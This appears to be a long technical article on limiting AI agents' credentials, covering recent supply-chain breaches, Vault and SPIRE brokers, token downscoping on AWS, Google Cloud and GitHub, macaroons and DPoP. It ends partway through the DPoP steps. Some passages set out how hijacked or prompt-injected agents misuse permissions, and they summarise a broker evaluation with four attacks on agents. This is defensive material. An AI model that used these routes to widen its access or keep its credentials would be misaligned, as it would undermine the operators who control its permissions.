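Aqua Security was still cleaning up when the attackers returned on 22 March. They used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials to upload two malicious Trivy packages there. The same evening they renamed and exposed all 44 repositories in Aqua Security's internal GitHub organisation within two minutes.

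OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Defaces Aqua Security’s Internal GitHub Org* (2026) traces this second action to a service account with administrator rights in the internal organisation and write access to the public one. OpenSourceMalware's researchers think the attackers took the account's long-lived token from a build machine. They infer this partly from GitHub's public activity record, which shows that the account created and deleted a branch in the same second, seven hours before the attack, as if someone were testing the token.

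The European Commission, which used Trivy, lost far more data. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys on 19 March. The key gave control over the Commission's other AWS accounts. The attackers began searching for more secrets that day. They also used the key to create a second key for an existing user.

The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data relating to the websites of up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

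The attack also reached LiteLLM, which developers use to build AI agents. The library lets programs call language models from different companies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March, and that the developers believe the compromise came through Trivy.

### Two earlier breaches

In October 2023, intruders who had broken into Okta's support system obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Here too, rotation was incomplete. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one service token and the credentials of three service accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. In November, an intruder used the credentials it had missed to enter its Atlassian systems, where it kept internal documents and source code.

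Wiz compares the Context.ai case with an attack on Microsoft by Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. In late 2023 the group guessed the password of an old test account and found an OAuth application with access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It then used OAuth applications to keep its access and read employees' email. Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little to stop the group, because it controlled applications that could request new ones.

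### If thieves steal the refresh tokens

The same objection applies to companies like Salesloft and Context.ai if the tokens they store for customers include refresh tokens. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, sees a pattern in which attackers break into a small vendor, take the tokens it holds for customers and use them to enter hundreds of companies.

Drift held refresh tokens, which Salesloft revoked on 20 August. Larsen and colleagues don't say whether the thieves had them too, but having them would explain how the thieves kept their access for ten days. If access tokens had lasted only five minutes, the thieves would have needed about 2,900 renewals per customer to stay connected throughout, which a script could easily handle.

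Shorter-lived access tokens probably wouldn't have stopped the Drift theft, but they would have made revocation take effect sooner. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after the issuer has cancelled the refresh token behind it. After that cancellation, a thief could stay connected for up to a day with a day-long token, but for no more than five minutes with a five-minute one.

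The issuer can also require further proof before it renews a token, such as a secret belonging to the application. That helps only if the thief hasn't stolen the secret too, and Wiz says the intruder may have taken Context.ai's application credentials. A private key is harder to steal if the company keeps it in separate hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. An intruder who controlled the company's servers could still use the hardware to sign requests, but only until the company removed the intruder.

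### What would have stopped each breach

The answers in this table are judgements based on the public facts. "Short lifetime" means that access tokens and keys last an hour or less and any refresh tokens are unchanged.

| Breach | Short lifetime | Narrow scope | Sender-constrained token | Prompt revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | No, if the thieves had refresh tokens | Less harm: support cases could have stayed out of reach | Yes, if the private key was out of the thieves' reach | Partly: by 11 August it would have saved Cloudflare's data |
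| Context.ai and Vercel | No, if the intruder had a refresh token | Probably, though the route from Google to Vercel is unknown | Yes, if the private key was out of the intruder's reach | Only before the intruder used the token to get further in |
| Trivy, 19 March | Probably, if nothing stolen in February could obtain new tokens | Less harm: fewer repositories to change | Not if the build job also held the private key | Yes, if it covered every stolen credential at once |
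| European Commission | Perhaps not: the attackers could create a lasting second key | Less harm: no second key and no control of other accounts | Not if the build machine also held the private key | Partly: the first alerts came five days after the theft |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Yes: weeks passed between theft and use | Less harm: fewer internal systems to enter | Probably, if the private key stayed at Cloudflare | Yes: the company missed four credentials |
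| Microsoft, 2023 | No: the intruders could obtain new tokens | Probably: a test application did not need corporate access | No: the intruders controlled the applications | Yes, if Microsoft had removed the old application's access beforehand |

A short lifetime would have helped most clearly at Cloudflare in 2023, where the stolen credentials went unused for weeks. At the European Commission, as in the Sysdig intrusion, the attackers used the stolen key to create another one, so a one-hour lifetime alone might not have been enough. If the stolen key had also lacked permission to create keys, they would have lost access when it expired, unless they had found another credential first.

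Narrow scope would have reduced the harm in all six cases, but it has to be set before the theft, often by someone with little reason to think about security. At Vercel, that person was an employee trying out an office tool. Stolen tokens can be revoked promptly only if the company knows they were taken. Context.ai found its intruder in March but didn't learn until April that the stolen data probably included its users' tokens.

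## How a broker issues a credential on demand

In most of these breaches, the thieves took credentials that someone had stored in advance. A credential broker reduces the need to store them, because it checks who is asking and for what, then creates a short-lived credential for that request. Vault, a product of the software company HashiCorp, is a well-known example. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* outlines Vault's part of the process. For an AI agent, the whole sequence looks like this:

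1. The agent's process proves its workload identity, which is an identity for running software that rests on where and how the software runs and not on a stored password.
2. The broker checks its policy to see whether this identity may have the credential it is requesting.
3. The broker logs in to the target service with its own account and creates the credential there.
4. The broker records a lease, which holds the credential's expiry time and the means to renew or revoke it.
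5. The agent receives the credential and uses it directly with the service.
6. If the agent needs more time, it renews the lease. When the lease ends, the broker deletes the credential.

HashiCorp's name for a credential made this way is a dynamic secret.

### A database user for one agent run

The coding agent that is fixing a slow login page may trace the problem to the company's PostgreSQL database. Vault can give the agent a database user that exists only for this run. Otherwise, a developer could paste the database password into the agent's configuration, where it would probably stay long after the bug was fixed.

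An operator has to set up Vault before it can issue credentials. According to HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine*, the operator gives Vault its own database user, known as the "root" user, with permission to create and delete other users. HashiCorp strongly recommends having Vault change this user's password immediately so that no person knows it. The operator also writes a role, which in Vault is a template containing the database commands that create a user and set its permissions. The operator could use these commands to limit the new user to reading the tables involved in logins. HashiCorp's sample role gives each user a lifetime of one hour, which renewals can extend to 24 hours in total.

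When the agent requests this role, Vault generates a username and password, runs the commands in the database and returns the username and password to the agent. The username in HashiCorp's sample reply seems to include the requester's name and the time of creation. If the database's log later shows a suspicious query, the company can trace it to one run of one agent, which it couldn't do if all its agents shared a password.

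Vault keeps the lease. HashiCorp's *lease*, the reference page for the command that looks one up, shows six fields. If the agent made its request at 09:00 and an operator checked at 09:20, they would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value at 09:20 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| id | database/creds/login-read/ and a unique string | Which role the agent requested, and which lease this is |
| issue_time | 09:00 | When Vault created the database user |
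| expire_time | 10:00 | When Vault will delete it |
| last_renewal | None | When the agent last extended the lease |
| renewable | True | Whether the agent may extend it |
| ttl | 40 minutes | The time left |

HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that an extension counts from the moment of the request, not from the old expiry time. If the agent asks for an hour at 09:50, the lease ends at 10:50. The agent can also shorten the lease by asking for five minutes when it has almost finished. Vault may grant less time than the agent requests, so the agent's software has to check the reply for the actual duration. No renewal can extend this lease past 09:00 the next day, after which the agent needs a new database user.

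When the lease runs out, Vault logs in to the database and deletes the user. The password normally works until that deletion succeeds. As a second safeguard, the operator can have the role's commands set an expiry time on the password, after which PostgreSQL refuses new logins. Vault can also revoke a lease early. If the agent finishes in six minutes, it should revoke its lease then, because otherwise the database user will remain, unused, for another 54 minutes.

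Vault also offers "static" roles, each linked to one permanent database user whose password Vault rotates on a schedule. Every agent with access to the role gets the same username and current password. Static roles therefore don't create a separate user for each run or delete the user at the end.

### Credentials with nothing to delete

When a program assumes an AWS role, the AWS Security Token Service (STS) returns a temporary key and a session token. AWS checks the expiry time on every request and refuses any made after that time. Nobody has to delete the credential, so it stops working on time even if the broker that requested it has crashed.

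That makes early cancellation harder, because an operator can't delete one STS session the way Vault deletes one database user. The operator can tell AWS to refuse all of a role's sessions that began before a given time, but this also interrupts every other agent using the role.

Vault can instead create an ordinary AWS user, with its own access key, for each lease. According to HashiCorp, Vault deletes the key from AWS as soon as someone revokes the lease, and during a break-in an operator can use a single command to revoke every AWS key Vault has issued. But ordinary AWS keys never expire, so a failed deletion leaves the company with a permanent key that it believes is gone. For a 15-minute task, an STS credential is probably safer because it soon expires anyway. The case for a key that Vault can delete is stronger when the credential has to last most of a day.

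### The agent's first credential

The agent still needs something to prove its identity with, which is known as the bootstrap or "secret zero" problem. If the operator saved a Vault password in the agent's configuration file, a thief who copied the file could request new database users at will. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) observes that agents already inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as GitHub tokens and cloud logins. A broker password would be another such credential, and more powerful than most.

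The alternative is attestation, in which the platform running the agent supplies evidence about it. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is the main software that implements it. *AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. A central SPIRE server signs identities, and a helper program runs on each machine. (SPIFFE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* gives the sequence for a machine rented from AWS:

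1. The helper gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
2. The server checks the document with AWS and issues the helper an identity of its own.
3. The server tells the helper which programs the operator has registered for this machine. It signs an identity for each one, and the helper stores these.
4. The AI agent's process starts and requests its identity from the helper over a local connection.
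5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects facts about it, such as its user account and file path.
6. If the facts match a registration, the helper returns that program's identity document.

The agent then presents this document to the broker. Otsuka and colleagues note that Vault has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21. The document is short-lived too; a sample token that Unit 42 published expires after five minutes.

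The local connection in step 4 requires no password. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes this as deliberate, and as the reason a helper may serve only programs on its own machine. A password here would bring back the original problem.

Attestation works less well on a developer's laptop, where no cloud company can confirm which machine is calling. SPIRE can use a private key held in a security chip, if the laptop has one, or a one-time code that someone must deliver when installing the helper. Surapani and colleagues list attestation outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem, which matters for coding agents because many run on laptops.

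*AIP*, which proposes a rival protocol, objects that SPIRE needs its own servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. The speed objection seems weak when a company runs the same registered agent many times, because the helper fetches identities before any program requests them (SPIFFE, 2020). It seems stronger when an agent invents new kinds of sub-agent as it works, because SPIRE has no registration for them.

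### What an attacker on the same machine gains

SPIRE recognises a process by its surroundings, which several processes can share. In an example from Unit 42, the operator registers an identity for anything that runs under a certain account in a certain section of a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Two agents with those settings would get the same identity, and the broker could not tell them apart. A script that a hijacked agent starts inside its own container would usually match those settings too. *Agent Authenticator* points out that the agent's own safeguards don't observe what such scripts do.

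Unit 42 demonstrated that an attacker with full administrator control of the machine can also obtain the identities of the other workloads running there. It had not seen this in a real attack, but it advises companies to treat control of a machine as control of every identity assigned to it. Intruders do reach machines like these. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in, carried out by an AI agent system, that exposed several credentials belonging to the company's services.

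The damage is limited because the helper can't create identities and can only pass on those that the server has assigned to its machine. A company can therefore protect its most sensitive programs by running them on other machines. Attestation also restricts an attacker more than a stored password, which a thief can copy and use from anywhere until someone changes it. With attestation, the attacker has to stay on the machine to get new identity documents, and those already taken soon expire.

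### Brokers that handle every request

Vault gives the agent a real password, and a hijacked agent can reveal it. Some designs avoid this by never giving the agent the credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare AI agents in which a separate program next to each agent holds the keys. The agent sends its requests to this program, which adds the key and forwards them to the outside service. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests, but only to approved destinations and at a limited rate, and cannot take the keys elsewhere. The keys include GitHub personal access tokens, so this design protects long-lived credentials without replacing them.

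In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a similar local broker that gives the agent permission for particular actions without revealing the secret. They have built a prototype, but they describe only a plan for testing it and report no test results.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes and tests a broker for agents that pass parts of a job to sub-agents. Dantuluri and Sundi both work at VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They assume that an attacker controls everything the language model outputs, so the broker has to contain the damage without relying on the model's judgement.

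One broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, turns a user's permission into a token signed with a secret that only the broker holds. When the main agent delegates part of the job to a sub-agent, the broker issues a second token that permits less, expires soon and works only for the sub-agent's workload identity. The sub-agent can't widen its token, because any change would invalidate the signature. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the caller's identity, the permitted actions and whether the token has been revoked. Revoking a token also cancels all the tokens derived from it.

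For comparison, the researchers built a system in which every sub-agent gets the same broad bearer token and the model decides what is allowed. By their account this is common practice, and they found no built-in limits in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. They then tried four attacks on both systems:

- hijacking an agent to misuse permissions it already has
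- using a stolen token from somewhere else
- getting an agent to take permissions its task doesn't need
- taking over a sub-agent that has too much access

All four attacks worked against the ordinary system and none worked against the broker. Another 11 attacks on the broker itself also failed, including attempts to guess its secret, remove a token's restrictions and use an expired token.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens it was given. Any correctly written signature check would do the same, so this mainly shows that the code has no gross error.

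To measure how much an attacker could do, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with the shared token could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. That average depends on how small the researchers made the tasks, and a real task might need dozens of actions. But as the company added more systems, the shared token would allow more actions while the broker's average would not grow.

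One further attack succeeded, as the researchers had expected. An attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use the victim's token. An intruder with administrator control of a machine, as in Unit 42's demonstration, could therefore probably get past this broker too.

The first of the four results is also easy to misread. Dantuluri and Sundi define that attack as using an agent's legitimate permissions for the attacker's purpose, but the broker doesn't check the purpose of an action. It can block misuse only when the action exceeds the token's limits. For example, an agent with permission to email a customer could still send that customer something harmful.

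The tests used scripted agents and an abstract list of actions. A working broker would have to translate real tool calls into actions like these, and mistakes in that translation could let forbidden actions through. The researchers have not released their code, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

### How brokers fail

A thief may steal the agent's login to the broker rather than a single credential it issued. In Vault this login is also a token, and whoever holds it can request anything the agent could. As with a stolen refresh token, short lifetimes on the issued credentials then offer little protection. But according to HashiCorp, revoking the login token also revokes every lease created with it, so once the company running the agent knows about the theft, it can remove all of the thief's database users in one step.

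The policy may also approve too much. A simple policy lists which roles each agent may request, regardless of the reason. If the coding agent may request access to the login tables, it will get it whether the bug requires it or an attacker's text in a ticket prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues want the broker to check whether the agent's next action fits the task that a person delegated. They concede that services have no widely adopted way to describe such a task that software could enforce. Without one, a company that wants its agents to keep working will be tempted to approve every request from a known agent. The company would still have short-lived credentials and a useful log, but a hijacked agent could get access to everything on its list.

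Leases can pile up if agents request new credentials without giving back old ones. The number of live leases is roughly the number of requests per hour multiplied by the lifetime in hours. If a company starts 500 agent runs an hour and each makes 20 requests, about 10,000 leases are live at any time if they last one hour, and 240,000 if they last 24 hours. HashiCorp's *Prevent lease explosions* warns that too many leases can exhaust the memory of one Vault server and then bring down the whole cluster, and it recommends the shortest workable lifetimes. Shortening them during a crisis doesn't help much, because existing leases keep their original lifetimes.

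Operators of Vault's paid edition can cap the number of leases. According to HashiCorp's *Enforce lease count quotas*, once the cap is reached, Vault refuses new leases to every client the cap covers. One agent stuck in a loop could therefore prevent the others from getting new credentials.

Deletion can fail without anyone noticing. If Vault can't reach the database when a lease expires, it tries six times, marks the lease "irrevocable" and stops, according to HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*. Operators have to check Vault's log to find the errors. They can then force Vault to drop the lease, but this removes only Vault's own record. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the database is switched off when the lease is dropped, yet Vault reports success and shows no remaining problems. In production, the database could come back online with the old user still in place.

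The database can also block the deletion of a temporary user. HashiCorp's *Vault Dynamic MySQL User Revocation Failure Operation DROP USER failed* describes this happening in MySQL with users that had created stored procedures or views. MySQL won't delete a user while such objects still refer to it. An agent with permission to create views could therefore prevent its own account from being deleted, by accident or because an attacker told it to.

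In other cases the deletion commands are wrong. Vault uses generic ones if the operator doesn't write any, and HashiCorp's *Vault Database Secret Engine Leaving Expired Credentials Utilizing a Custom revocation statement* reports that these sometimes don't match how the database names its users. Expired users then accumulate. An operator can catch this by creating a test user, letting its lease expire and checking in the database itself whether the user is gone.

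Even a successful deletion may not disconnect someone who is already logged in. *When watching a lease, it's not getting revoked*, a post on HashiCorp's user forum, describes PostgreSQL connections that stayed open after Vault revoked their credentials. The poster added a command meant to close them, but then reported odd behaviour from connections that stay open to listen for notifications.

Finally, the broker is a valuable target. An attacker who controls Vault also controls its "root" database user, and can create new users with any permissions that user can grant. The SPIRE server is similarly exposed. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) scored possible attacks on SPIRE by multiplying impact by likelihood. The top four all involved the server itself stealing or misrepresenting identities. The scores are the reviewers'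 estimates and don't measure how often anyone breaks into such servers.

Cappos and colleagues also doubted that protecting the signing key separately would help, since an attacker who controlled the server could still get false identities signed. They considered splitting the signing among several parties so that no server could sign alone, but decided it wasn't worth the added complexity. With Vault, a company can at least limit the "root" user to the permissions its agents need, which keeps an intruder from using that account to create anything with broader permissions.

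## Narrowing what a token permits

Limiting Vault's "root" user puts a ceiling on every database user that Vault creates with it. Cloud services and code hosts have their own ways to start with a broad credential and derive one that permits less, a practice known as downscoping. They nearly all follow the same rule, which is that the new token permits at most what the parent permits and the added limits also allow:

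derived permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ added limits

Suppose the parent token can read and write files, and the limits allow reading and deleting. The new token can only read, because the parent can't delete and the limits don't allow writing. At worst, a mistake in the limits leaves the new token as powerful as its parent, so it is fairly safe to let software write new limits for every task.

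The agent should receive only the derived token, while the broker keeps the parent. If the agent held both, a hijacked agent would use the broader one.

### One folder for 15 minutes

To find out why the login page is slow, the coding agent may need the login server's logs, which the company keeps in one folder of an AWS storage bucket. The company already has a role that can read and write every bucket:

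```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

ListBucket means listing the files in a bucket, GetObject means reading a file, and PutObject means writing one. The asterisk stands for every bucket and file. For this task, the broker writes a much narrower session policy:

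```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-logs",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "login/*"}}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-logs/login/*",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject"
    }
  ]
}
```

The broker sends this policy to AWS with the role's name, a duration of 900 seconds and a session name. According to AWS's reference page for this call, *AssumeRole*, the session name appears in AWS's logs, so using the ticket number as the session name makes it easy to trace each request to a task.

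If AWS issues the credential at 09:00, the agent's requests turn out like this:

| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files in login/ at 09:05 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read login/today.log at 09:05 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read payments/today.log at 09:05 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Overwrite login/today.log at 09:05 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete login/today.log at 09:05 | No | No | Refused |
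| Read login/today.log at 09:20 | Yes | Yes | Refused, because the credential has expired |

If the broker had mistakenly allowed deletion in the session policy, AWS would still refuse the fifth request because the role doesn't allow deletion.

Small errors in the policy matter more when they make it too broad. Without the condition on listing, the agent could see the name of every file in the bucket. Without the slash after "login" in the last resource line, the policy would also cover a folder called "login-backups".

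### Who gets to write the session policy

In AWS's version of the rule, the parent is the role, not the caller. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that AWS ignores the caller's own permissions while the caller is using the role. An agent with almost no permissions of its own therefore gets administrator rights if it assumes an administrator role. The session policy is also optional, so an agent that can make the request itself can omit it.

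Clever (2019), an education software company, describes a program that narrows its own access. Its file-transfer service had a role that was allowed to assume itself, and the service did this with a session policy that limited which stored files it could reach. Clever later used the same design in its data pipeline. The company calls this a "double check" that stops an isolated coding error from becoming a critical failure. The design works well for that purpose, but it wouldn't contain a hijacked agent, because the process still holds the broad credential. Anyone who stole that credential could also have the role assume itself again before each session expired.

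The intersection rule has an exception, because an AWS bucket can have its own policy. AWS's *Permissions for GetFederationToken*, which covers a related way of getting temporary credentials, explains that such a policy can grant extra permissions to a session it names. A company that relies on session policies should therefore check its bucket policies too. A denial in a bucket's policy also overrides any permission granted elsewhere. If nothing should ever delete the logs, the company can deny deletion there, and a mistake by the broker can't undo it.

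AWS limits the text of a session policy to 2,048 characters, including the names of any stored policies that the request refers to. The policy for the login logs is about 260 characters without spaces, which leaves room to list a few dozen folders but not several hundred files. AWS also compresses the policy and applies a separate limit to the result, so a request can fail even when the policy text is within the 2,048-character limit.

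A session can last up to 12 hours if the role's settings allow it. But when a program uses one role to assume another, AWS caps the new session at an hour. A broker that runs on AWS often has a role of its own, and the cap then applies to every credential it hands out.

### Google Cloud's access boundaries

Google Cloud calls its equivalent a Credential Access Boundary. The broker first gets an ordinary access token for a service account, an account meant for software. It then sends Google this token with a list of rules and receives a narrower token. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, each rule names a storage bucket, sets the maximum permissions there, and can include a condition that restricts the rule to certain files.

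For the login logs, the broker would name the bucket, choose Google's "Storage Object Viewer" role as the maximum, and add a condition that file names must start with "login/". The agent could then read the logs but not list them. When a program lists files, Google checks the bucket's name against the condition, and that name doesn't start with "login/". To allow listing, the condition needs a second part that checks which folder the program asked to list. An operator who doesn't know this may conclude that the condition is broken and remove it, which would let the agent read every file in the bucket.

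Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* restricts the method to Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service. For its other services, Google suggests creating several service accounts with different permissions. That works for a few standing jobs, but not for thousands of tasks that each need slightly different permissions.

The exchange request has no field for the token's lifetime. Google's sample response shows a lifetime of one hour, and a broker that needs a 15-minute token probably has to start with a 15-minute parent token. Google also offers and recommends a method in which the broker downloads cryptographic material and uses it to create narrowed tokens itself for a set period, such as an hour. The broker then doesn't have to contact Google's servers for each token, which is useful if many agents need different limits.

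### GitHub's installation tokens

On GitHub, the broker proves that it represents the company's app by sending a JWT signed with the app's private key. The request can then list the repositories and permissions that the token should have:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["login-service"],
  "permissions": {"contents": "write", "pull_requests": "write"}
}
```

GitHub returns a token with these permissions in this repository, along with its expiry time. The request can't exceed what the company granted to the app. If the request omits the permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions.

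The coding agent only has to put its fix on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code, and open a pull request so that somebody can review the change before merging it into the main code. But GitHub's "contents" permission covers commits, branches, releases and merges together, so the token that lets the agent save its fix may also let it merge the fix or publish a release. The company has to prevent that with other settings, such as a rule that a person must approve every merge. The token request also can't limit access to one folder.

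GitHub finished moving to a new token format in October 2026. The tokens are about 520 characters long, up from 40. GitHub (2026) warns that software that removes secrets from logs may match only the old pattern and so leave the new tokens in the logs.

The main limits of the three methods, as of late 2026, are:

| | AWS session policy | Google Cloud access boundary | GitHub installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
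| Narrowest access | One operation on one file | One role's permissions on files whose names start the same way | Read or write access to one type of data in one repository |
| Size limit | 2,048 characters; one written policy and up to 10 stored ones | 10 rules; one boundary per token | 500 named repositories |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes to 12 hours; one hour by default | One hour in Google's sample | One hour |
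| Not supported | Two calls that request further temporary credentials | Everything except Cloud Storage | GitHub Packages, according to its guide |

### Token exchange and detailed requests

Google's exchange request uses OAuth Token Exchange, a general method standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program sends an issuer its current token and asks for a different one, and can name the service and scope it wants. It can also send a second token that identifies the agent, so that the new token can record both the user and the agent acting for that user. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent to the record.

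RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one. Each issuer decides whether it does, so Dantuluri and Sundi rate the standard's support for narrowing as partial. The exchange doesn't normally cancel the old token, so an agent that exchanges its own token for a narrower one still has the broader one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, requires each token to name the server it is for. Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed the July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules and found that this requirement stops one server from reusing an agent's token at another. They also found that the rules do not narrow a token when one agent delegates to the next.

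Both methods still depend on what a scope can express. The scope "email.send", for example, has no place for a recipient. RFC 9396, a standard from 2023, lets a program replace the short scope name with a structured description. If a mail service had defined a type called "send_email", an agent could request this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "send_email",
    "actions": ["send"],
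    "recipient": "customer@example.com",
    "max_messages": 1
  }]
}
```

The user could then approve one message to one person instead of letting the agent email anyone. RFC 9396 gives the example of a payment, with the amount and the payee written into the request. But the standard defines only a general format. Each service still has to define its own types, explain them clearly to users, and check every request against them. To enforce a one-message limit, the service would also have to count messages, which a signature check can't do.

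### Tokens that the holder can restrict

When a main agent hands out hundreds of small jobs, contacting the token issuer for each one may be impractical. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

They rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short tag. Anyone with the key can compute the tag, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the key. Suppose the issuer has a secret key K and wants to give the main agent access to one bucket until 09:15. It computes three tags, using each one as the key for the next:

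- T0 = H(K, "token 81")
- T1 = H(T0, "bucket = example-logs")
- T2 = H(T1, "expires = 09:15")

The main agent receives the three pieces of text and T2, but not K, T0 or T1. To give a sub-agent access to just the login folder, it adds another line:

- T3 = H(T2, "folder = login")

The sub-agent receives all four pieces of text and T3. When it makes a request, the storage service repeats the calculation with K. If the result matches T3, nobody has altered the text, and the service checks that the request obeys every restriction.

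A sub-agent that wants the payments folder could delete the last line, but it would then have to present T2, which it never received and can't compute from T3. Changing "login" to "payments" fails too, because computing the new tag also requires T2. Similarly, the main agent can't remove the expiry time without T1. Both agents can only add restrictions.

The weakness is that the storage service needs K, or has to ask someone who has it. An intruder who steals K can create tokens with no restrictions at all. Biscuit tokens, a later design, avoid this by using digital signatures:

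1. The issuer signs the original permissions together with a new public key. It gives the agent the token and the matching private key.
2. To add a restriction, the agent signs it with that private key, together with another new public key.
3. The agent passes on the longer token and only the newest private key.

Anyone can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key. A sub-agent that deleted the last restriction would have to prove it holds the earlier private key, which it never received.

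Both designs protect the main agent's access from its sub-agents. They don't help if the main agent is hijacked, because it can use its own token in full or pass it on unrestricted. The service also has to support the format. PyPI uses macaroons as its tokens for uploading packages, but AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub don't accept either design for the access described here. A company can still use either design inside its own systems, for example between its agents and a broker that holds the real credentials.

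### When nothing narrower is available

Some services don't offer tokens that are narrow enough. According to GitHub's guide to GitHub Packages, its service for distributing packaged code, the service accepts only classic personal access tokens, although GitHub also lists a "packages" permission for installation tokens. A classic token can be limited to reading packages, but not to reading one package. If a service offers only a key with full access, a company can keep the key in a separate program that forwards approved requests, as in the healthcare design, but the company then has to write and maintain the restrictions itself.

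Other permissions grant more than they appear to. Until October 2026, an app that needed to create repositories on GitHub had to have a permission that also let it delete them and transfer them to other owners. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that administrators had to either reject such apps or accept the risk, and it has now added a permission that covers only creation. An agent that sets up a new repository for each project no longer needs permission to delete old ones, provided somebody updates its app.

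AWS's ready-made "ReadOnlyAccess" policy is a more worrying example because it sounds like the careful choice. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to AWS policies, counts 3,061 permitted actions. These include reading any file in any storage bucket and reading the settings of Lambda programs, where developers often keep credentials. An agent with this policy can't change anything directly, but it may well find credentials that let it do so. IAMTrail suggests another AWS policy, "ViewOnlyAccess", for people who only need to see how an account is configured.

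Several narrow tokens can also add up to broad access. The intersection rule applies to each token separately, but an agent can use everything its tokens permit. If one token permits reading a private repository and another permits posting public comments, the agent can publish the private code, although neither token alone would allow that. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so a sub-agent may receive tokens from several others. They consider limiting this kind of accumulation one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

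Narrowing is hardest when nobody knows at the start what the task will need, as with the login bug. The agent can start with few permissions and ask the broker for more, but either the broker or a person has to decide whether to grant them. If the broker grants every request, starting narrow only slows an attacker down by one request. If a person decides, the agent has to wait, and a person who gets dozens of these requests a day will probably stop reading them.

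A reasonable compromise is to first give the agent read access to the few repositories that might contain the bug, and then write access to the one where it finds it. This would still expose more code than the fix requires, but a hijacked agent could damage only one repository. AWS can also draft a policy from the log of what a role has used. That suits a backup job, which does the same thing every night, better than an agent whose next ticket may be about something unrelated.

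### How much of their access agents use

It is hard to find direct measurements of how much of their access AI agents use. Dantuluri and Sundi compared shared and narrowed tokens in a simulation, so their results can't show how far real agents' permissions exceed what they need.

In one plausible case, an agent that reads login logs needs two kinds of action, listing and reading. If an operator gives it AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, it gets 3,061 actions and uses fewer than one in a thousand. That ratio is only a rough measure of the excess access. It ignores that the policy covers every bucket when the agent needs one folder. It also counts all actions equally, although many of the unused ones only show harmless settings and a few, such as reading files that contain passwords, account for most of the danger. A study that counted unused permissions across thousands of agents would have the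 same problems.

Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits in three popular toolkits. They also cite independent work that examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, none of these checked whether the agent was authorized to use the specific values in a model's request, such as the recipient of a payment. Developers can add such limits, but those who accept the defaults give every sub-agent all the access the main agent has.

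## Tying a token to the agent that received it

Narrowly scoping a token limits what a thief can do with it, but a thief can use a bearer token from anywhere. If someone steals a copy of the coding agent's GitHub token and sends it from their own laptop, it passes the same checks as the original.

The agent also has to show its token to every service it calls, so a dishonest or compromised service can collect tokens and try them elsewhere. The audience field prevents this if every service checks it, but *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) reports that many deployments have found audience limits too cumbersome. DPoP makes the token sender-constrained, so a service that collects it can't use it elsewhere without the agent's private key.

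### How DPoP works

In DPoP, the agent signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

1. The agent generates a key pair.
2. It asks the issuer for an access token and attaches a proof, which is a small JWT that contains the public key and is signed with the private key.
3. The issuer checks the proof and ties the access token to a fingerprint of the public key. In a signed token, the fingerprint is one of the fields.
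4. For every request to the service, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
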